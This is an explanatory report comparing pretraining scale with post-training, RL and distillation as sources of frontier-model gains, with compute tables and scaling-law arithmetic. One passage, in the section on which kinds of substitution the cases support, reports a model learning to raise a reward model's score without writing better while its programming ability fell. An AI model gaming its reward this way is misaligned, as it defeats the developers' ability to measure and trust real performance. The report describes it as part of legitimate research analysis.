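# Pretraining scale, post-training and parameter counts: where the gains in frontier language models come from

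## How a frontier model is trained and what its size means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given moment, and each generation has scored higher than the last on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It is hard to tell why, because developers tend to change several things at once. They train on more text, build larger networks, add further training after the main training run, and let the finished model run longer on each question. Some observers attribute the gains to the main run, others to the training that follows it, and others to the extra time spent on each question.

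The figure people cite most often in this dispute is the number of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. "Model size" here always means the number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

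### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining comes first and has traditionally taken most of the computation. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The method can use so much text because no human has to label it. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material.

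A token count doesn't measure how useful the tokens are for training. Moonshot's researchers tested this on an early version of Kimi K2. When they trained it on ten passes over the same encyclopedia text, it scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With one pass over ten rephrased versions of that text, it scored 28.9%.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the two. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data usually shifts from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, falls quickly. The stage is short compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a fully open model was trained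 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training, and then another 50 or 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents.

Short stages can matter a good deal, though. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch to see what each stage contributes. A model with 1 billion parameters solved 6% of a set of school mathematics problems when fine-tuning directly followed pretraining. With 50 billion tokens of extra training in between, mostly on mathematics, it solved 21%. Without that middle stage, reinforcement learning left the model worse on several measures than fine-tuning alone did. So a gain that appears after reinforcement learning may depend heavily on data from an earlier stage. It makes sense to count the middle stage as part of pretraining, since it still produces a base model, meaning the model before post-training.

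### Post-training and distillation

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training covers everything done to change that. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but on examples of requests paired with good responses. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used older and specialised models to write candidate responses, which human and machine judges then filtered. To teach the model to use software tools, Moonshot gathered more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, simulated users with tasks that called for these tools, and kept only the attempts that met written criteria.

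In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts instead of copying a given response. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version that replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final number in the answer to a mathematics problem is right. For code, the check can be whether the program passes its tests.

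The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning. The training rewarded only correct answers and use of a required format. DeepSeek then used a four-stage pipeline to produce the better-known DeepSeek-R1.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards works only if the starting model at least occasionally succeeds. If every attempt at a problem fails, no attempt scores above the others and there is nothing to reinforce. Moonshot chose RL problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the fine-tuned model already solved them, because very easy and very hard problems give little signal.

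Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). The student can learn to imitate text the teacher has written. DeepSeek uses a more elaborate form in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It first trains a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning and then RL. A single student model then generates its own text and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the specialists.

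The gains from distillation can be large. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites a comparison from the DeepSeek-R1 work on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A distilled model of 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems at the first attempt, while a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale RL solved 47.0%. The comparison covers only one exam and one model size, but it shows how a small model can score far higher than its own training alone would allow. The student's figures don't include the teacher's computation.

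### Total parameters, active parameters and the cost of a run

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in such a layer and uses 8 for each token, plus one that is always on. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes. Total parameters are all the parameters it holds, and active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active parameters.

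The active number governs the arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues give the reasoning behind the usual rule. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

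With N for parameters and D for tokens, people call this the 6ND rule. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on ordinary decimal numbers. For Kimi K2:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would also be called "a trillion-parameter model", but training it on the same text would take 6 × 1 trillion × 15.5 trillion, or about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly thirty times as much.

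The rule leaves out the computation that grows with context length. Kaplan and colleagues show that this part is small when the context is short relative to the network's width. Kimi K2 is well inside that range, with a width of 7,168 and a context length of 4,096 tokens for most of its pretraining. Moonshot also describes a late phase of 460 billion tokens, which may or may not be included in the 15.5 trillion, but the difference changes the compute estimate by at most 3%. RL and preliminary experiments require additional compute.

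The table applies the rule to five models. The inputs for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the two dense models, come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The inputs for the other three come from their developers' reports.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
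| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 475 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 has six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer than a fifth as many for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K2, yet its pretraining took more than four fifths as much computation. Even a correct total is therefore not enough to work out how many parameters a model uses for each token or how much computation its pretraining took.

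The total parameter count still affects performance. In small controlled experiments, Moonshot held the active parameters fixed and added experts, and the loss fell each time. A model with 48 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times less computation to reach the same loss as one with 8 times as many. Adding experts also made the infrastructure more complicated. Models from different generations can differ in quality even when trained with equal computation. Moonshot credits changes in design, training and data with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2.

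Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it answers. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 65 billion operations per token for Kimi K2. The model would have to process about 46 trillion tokens for users before its total inference compute matched its pretraining compute.

A developer or user can raise inference compute by letting the model write longer reasoning or make several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten therefore has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts, although somebody then has to recognise the right answer. With very long texts, the number of active parameters is no longer a reliable guide to computation per token. At a million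 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computation per token of the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, despite having more active parameters, because DeepSeek redesigned how the model processes earlier text.

### Scaling laws and the balance of size and data

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data or computation grow. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5% when there was ample text. They advised developers to spend extra computation mostly on size, using ten times the computation to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens.

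Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Part of the earlier error lay in the learning rate, which Kaplan's team had lowered on the same schedule in every run, so that training on less text looked less effective than it can be. Their own formula has three terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

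E is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data.

For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the fitted formula gives a size penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. Chinchilla had the same compute budget but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Its penalties are 0.084 and 0.163, which add up to 0.247, compared with 0.303 for Gopher. The prediction held up when Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model: Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad examination of academic subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

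The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it. The ratio stays nearly constant at every scale because the exponents α and β are nearly equal, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites work in which better data lowered the best ratio. The rule comes from dense models, so the ratios in the table for mixture-of-experts models are only loosely comparable with it. For a dense model of 1 trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

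Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands. Developers do this because the compute-optimal balance minimises only training compute, and a popular model also needs compute to serve its users. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the two together, counting six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token in use. If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same quality with 17% less total compute.

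*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also considers repeated attempts. A model one tenth the size can make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one, and the best choice shifts to much smaller models trained on much more text. The models in the study all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier systems is an extrapolation.

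It is less clear how long the extra text keeps helping. Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau in a small model even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though it improved more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary runs predicts. Qi and colleagues found that the test accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from about 46% to 52% between 20 and 80 billion tokens, then by less than a point over the next 80 billion. They also compared this model with a 4-billion-parameter one on mathematics problems after RL. With equal pretraining compute, the smaller model solved 20.1% and the larger one 15.7%. With 160 billion tokens each, the smaller model solved 17.5% and the larger one 27.8%, so the larger model did better only when it had enough text to learn from.

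### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that post-training can substitute for pretraining scale has at least three meanings, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

With heavier post-training, a developer can reach the same score on a chosen test with a smaller pretraining run. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the saving in pretraining at about tenfold in one case. The saving may differ from test to test, and a developer may be able to make it only once.

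*Continued progress on a fixed base model* means that the developer stops enlarging the pretraining run and keeps improving one base model by post-training alone. DeepSeek-R1 was one such step, starting from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. The claim is that progress continues over many such steps, so establishing it takes more than a large first gain. Scores would have to keep rising as the developer uses more computation for RL on the same base model.

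On one reading, post-training can improve every ability as much as a larger pretraining run would. A single lasting exception would disprove this, and factual knowledge is the obvious candidate. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, given more time to think, comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks but falls behind on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, where a model has to act over many steps. This comparison is only suggestive. Both models went through the same kind of post-training, so it tests the effect of longer thinking rather than more post-training. V4-Pro also had both more parameters and almost four times the pretraining compute, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

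## The case that post-training can replace a larger pretraining run

Claiming that post-training can replace pretraining requires a way to compare their effects. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an improvement, and a model without the improvement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that test as much as five times the training compute would have.

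Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results, which often allowed only a lower bound. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The review also covered prompting methods and programs wrapped around a model, which fall outside post-training as defined here because they change no parameters.

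The measure applies to one test at a time, and results can vary widely between tests. By the same estimates, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained the equivalent of more than 3,900 times the compute at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests. Extra pretraining tends to help more evenly across tests.

This view gained much of its present strength after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", meaning a model trained with RL to write out long reasoning before it answers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the case as strongly as anyone: "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". Their main example is OpenAI, which by their account improved its flagship models for 18 months on one old base model. They call this an "existence proof of the efficacy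 of post-training". They also write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs. So even they claim only that post-training can sustain progress for a long time by itself, not that pretraining has stopped working.

### The tenfold saving

Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI argues that new reasoning techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

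In the illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same overall performance takes $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. The amounts are only illustrative, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million.

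Post-training costs $2 million in both versions of the example but achieves more in one of them, so the saving comes from a better method rather than from moving money between stages. A developer can make this saving only once. After that, it has to find another such method or spend more on this one.

Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains the calculation. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models from their training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Similar comparisons between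 versions of Anthropic's Claude gave factors from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models themselves probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed these pairings. If o1 or the newer Claude started from a better base model than Epoch AI assumed, some of the gain came from pretraining. But the fitted curve does not account for improvements in pretraining methods over the same period, which Epoch AI thinks could make the estimate too low.

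Longer thinking is a bigger complication. In the Claude comparison, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it answered, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to those extra tokens and half to reasoning training. Because the two effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. A developer that wanted to keep the cost of each answer fixed would then save about two thirds of its pretraining rather than nine tenths, which is still a large saving for so little training.

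The tenfold figure also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose a smaller base model because experiments on a larger one would have taken too long and it was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI does not argue that a smaller base was better in itself.

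Post-training may also be a developer's only way to get a gain equivalent to that of a much larger pretraining run, because beyond a certain size such a run isn't possible. Epoch AI notes that there is not enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, at least without synthetic data.

### Why the first gains were cheap

When post-training takes 1% of the compute that pretraining takes, a developer can increase it tenfold and add little to the total cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, making this point in January 2025: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Amodei said RL was still early on its scaling curve and expected companies to raise spending on it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

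Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. OpenAI's o3 fits that pace. It came out four months after o1 and used ten times the training compute, which almost certainly refers to RL compute. The table applies that rate from a starting share of 1% and holds pretraining at 100 units.

| Months | Post-training compute | Total compute | Rise in total since the row above |
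|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

After eight months the two stages use equal amounts of compute. The next tenfold increase requires more than five times the whole previous budget. OpenAI's published curves suggest that accuracy on mathematics rises by a similar amount each time RL compute is multiplied by the same factor. If so, the three increases in the table bring similar gains, but the first takes 9 units and the third takes 900.

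After that, RL can grow only as fast as the total budget. Epoch AI put that growth at about fourfold a year in 2025, whereas growing tenfold every four months would mean a thousandfold a year. The period of cheap RL growth is even shorter for a developer that has already taken the tenfold saving. In the dollar illustration, post-training starts at $2 million and pretraining at $20 million, so at the same pace post-training catches up in four months.

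This is why Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. The argument does not settle whether later spending should go to pretraining or RL, and Epoch AI allowed that total compute could start growing again through more of either.

At the start of 2026, some developers could still do much more post-training without adding much to their total compute. Kourabi and Patel estimated that the team behind the Chinese Qwen models was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. But RL also needs tasks with checkable results, which someone has to build. They report that a simulated copy of a website for a model to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One project that turned public code changes into programming tasks started with 450,000 changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks.

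### Gains on a base model known to be unchanged

Epoch AI had to guess which base model o1 was built on. DeepSeek and Cursor have each said that they kept the same base model and applied more post-training, so there is no such uncertainty about their models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. In each of 10,400 steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to DeepSeek, training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU hours in total, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million at the same hourly price. Excluding trial runs on a smaller model, the extra training therefore cost about 5% as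 much as training DeepSeek-V3.

The rise from 15.6% slightly overstates the effect of reasoning training, because it starts from a base model with no post-training. The released DeepSeek-V3, which had ordinary post-training on the same base, solved 39.2%, and R1 solved 79.8%. But V3 was trained partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so 39.2% may be too high a baseline. Longer answers also account for some of the gain. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

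The journal version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which gives the base model some of the credit. DeepSeek had pretrained that model on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. The result is strong evidence that a little RL can greatly improve a good base model, but it can't show that the same RL would improve a weak one as much.

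The second case scales compute much further. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 1 in 2025. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor then scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least 5% as much compute as its pretraining. The move to Composer 1.5 would then roughly match the second tenfold step in the table above, which nearly doubles total compute.

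Cursor concludes that "RL for coding can be continually scaled with predictable intelligence improvements". The announcement shows the results only as charts, but *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores. CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public tests, the first of bug fixing and the second of command-line work.

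| Model | Base model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Not named | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Its own | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

With twenty times as much RL, scores rose by 6 to 9 points on each test. The gains on the two public tests matter most, because Cursor designs CursorBench and trains its models to work in its own editor. These gains came when post-training already took substantial compute. But Cursor does not report what the same compute would have achieved as extra pretraining, so we can't calculate how much pretraining the added RL could replace. Composer 1.5 also learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of context, so the amount of RL was not the only change.

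Composer 2 gained more than Composer 1.5 had on two of the three tests. It also had a new base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but in Cursor's tests that base scored below Composer 1.5 on all three, by 8 points on CursorBench and by less than a point on the other two. Most of the improvement on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench therefore came from what Cursor added. (On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, which would leave Composer 2 almost no gain.) Cursor's training combined further pretraining on code with RL, and the two worked together. In a trial on a smaller model, Cursor found that more of this pretraining led to higher reward after an identical RL run.

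Cursor post-trained the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint again in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports a substantial improvement over Composer 2, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor has perhaps the clearest record of progress on a fixed base, but alongside Composer 2.5 it announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, and expected a major leap.

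### Which kind of substitution the cases support

The evidence is strongest for the first of the three meanings, that heavier post-training lets a developer reach a given score with a smaller pretraining run. The size of the saving is less certain, because the tenfold estimate comes from models whose base models outsiders had to guess. DeepSeek's base model is known, but Epoch AI had too few comparable models to fit a curve, so it could not estimate the saving there.

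There is real but limited evidence that post-training can keep improving a fixed base model. DeepSeek-R1 is a single large improvement that began when post-training made up a small share of total compute. Composer 1.5 is more informative because its scores kept rising after post-training compute had exceeded pretraining compute, but it adds only one more improvement, in one field.

The cases count against the third meaning, that post-training can improve every ability as a larger pretraining run would. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME, but only 30.1% to V3's 24.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1 scored lower than V3, at 63.7% to 68.0%. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. Creative writing was among the areas that barely improved.

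Part of the reason is the reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but to score an essay DeepSeek had to use a reward model, and R1 could learn to raise its score without writing better. In one run the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. DeepSeek gave a different reason for R1's small gain on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where it improved only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Each attempt took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering. Cursor's later results suggest that this limit was largely practical. Better tasks and faster testing can extend RL to more kinds of work, as long as the results can be checked.

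## The case that pretraining scale still sets the limit

People who think pretraining still sets the limit usually accept that RL produced large gains in 2024 and 2025. They attribute those gains to an unusually low starting point and think further progress will again depend on better base models.

### A rise that happens once

RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small share of the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so it could grow about 27-fold before matching pretraining. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 20% for R1.

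OpenAI probably had similar room to increase RL compute without buying more chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that the RL for o3 took about as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4, and that AI companies already had enough chips for about 30 times more. If RL compute kept growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3, it would reach that limit in six months.

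After that, RL can grow only as fast as the whole budget, but this doesn't settle how developers should divide the budget between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that they should put compute into both. It fits a joint scaling law to pretraining and RL, and in its projections the best share for RL rises as total compute grows. These projections extrapolate the fitted formula to models that nobody trained.

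The boost may also come once per base model rather than only once. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, suspects that OpenAI releases each new base model with a little RL and adds more in later versions. He writes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the last versions built on an old base then almost match the first version built on a stronger one. On this account, RL supplies much of the progress between releases, but each new round of easy gains needs a new base model.

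### Why RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds

A common form of RL gives the model a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt with the others. *LatentRevise* (2026) gives the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

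Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it succeeds one time in 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. With three successes, a typical result, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 4.5 and each wrong one about −0.2, and the model can learn from the difference. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is only 0.6%. In more than 99 out of 100 groups of 64 attempts, every attempt fails and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from attempts the developer has paid for.

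Reinforcement learning can fail when the base model never solves the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. None earned any reward, although two ran for about five times as long as the others. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, all the methods solved the task.

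When the base model's success rate is low, RL can also reinforce a wrong procedure. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a simple constructed case, in which the model can choose a correct procedure that always gets the reward or a wrong one that gets it half the time by luck. RL strengthens the correct procedure if the base model picks it often enough at the start, but otherwise RL can converge on the wrong one.

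More pretraining is one way to raise the starting rate. In the experiments behind the joint scaling law, models with lower pretraining loss reached higher rewards with the same RL compute. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster as RL continued. Parameter count had a weaker effect on that speed, so the evidence for longer pretraining is clearer than the evidence for larger models.

But a developer can get a first success in other ways, such as starting with easier problems or fine-tuning the model on worked solutions before RL begins. *LatentRevise* also proposes a way to recover a training signal from groups in which every attempt failed. The benefit of a better base model also levels off on any given problem. Raising the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20 makes learning possible, but a further rise to one in 5 only increases the chance of a useful group from 96% to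 almost 100%. So the argument implies a minimum standard for the base model that depends on the task. It is strongest at the frontier, where developers want models to do things that current ones almost never manage.

### Hardware, serving costs and timing

Even if larger pretraining runs still improve models, a shortage of chips could explain why developers stopped enlarging them for a while. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's, would have occupied around half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed them for experiments and for its users. Even the smaller run for GPT-4.5 had to be split across several clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough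 compute.

The table gives Nesov's estimates of when larger clusters would arrive, from the 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*. The compute column shows how much compute one model could use in about three and a half months of training.

| Year | Training system | Compute for one model | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $4–5 billion |
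| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Not specified | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $140 billion |

Compute for the largest runs therefore rises about 2,000-fold in six years. After that, Nesov expects investors to stop paying for larger systems unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold rise would take until about 2050. In a later comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he moved the date for the compute in the last row to about 2030.

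A developer also has to serve the finished model, and memory limits how large that model can be. To answer efficiently, a model should fit in the memory of a group of chips connected closely enough to work as one machine. At one byte per parameter, 10 trillion parameters need 10 terabytes. According to Nesov, such a group holds 0.6 terabytes with H100 chips, 20 terabytes in the GB300 racks that companies were installing in 2026, and 147 terabytes in racks he expects them to install in large numbers in 2028. He concludes that models with about 2 trillion total parameters were practical in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and that 200 trillion will be practical in 2028.

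On this view, no model before late 2025 had combined large-scale pretraining with extensive RL, so the value of large pretraining had not been fairly tested. The explanation is plausible, but Nesov infers the sizes of closed models from prices and hardware, and his timeline has changed. He had earlier expected Google and Anthropic to take the next large step in late 2026 or early 2027, while OpenAI was still catching up to their 2025 models. By autumn 2026, he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were already serving models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters.

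In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (2025), Trevor Chow tested whether more pretraining still improved models. He used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. Meta had little time to improve its methods between releases, so differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect pretraining compute. Chow extended the trend to GPT-4.5 and found that its scores were on or above it. He concludes that pretraining still worked, but that developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

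He expects serving costs to push developers back to larger models. Customers use a model for many things, so a developer that relies on RL has to train it in many fields, and RL in one field can damage abilities in another. Long reasoning also makes every answer expensive, while a larger model may need fewer tokens to reach the same result. Since compute per answer is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, a model with four times the active parameters is cheaper to run if it needs less than a quarter of the tokens. A developer with enough users would then recover the cost of the larger pretraining run. The saving depends on how much shorter the answers get, which may vary between tasks.

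Serving cost can therefore explain both the pause and the return. But Epoch AI is unsure how much this cost influenced OpenAI's choice of a smaller base for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into one that was cheap to serve. Redwood Research found that the public evidence from 2025 was consistent with a shortage of good text, but also with low returns from pretraining on more text of reasonable quality. The hardware account explains why developers waited, but doesn't show how much they would have gained by going ahead.

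### Who should count the teacher's compute?

A small new model that matches a large old one may still depend on a large pretraining run. If it learned from a larger model, somebody had to pay to train that model. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that went into the larger one.

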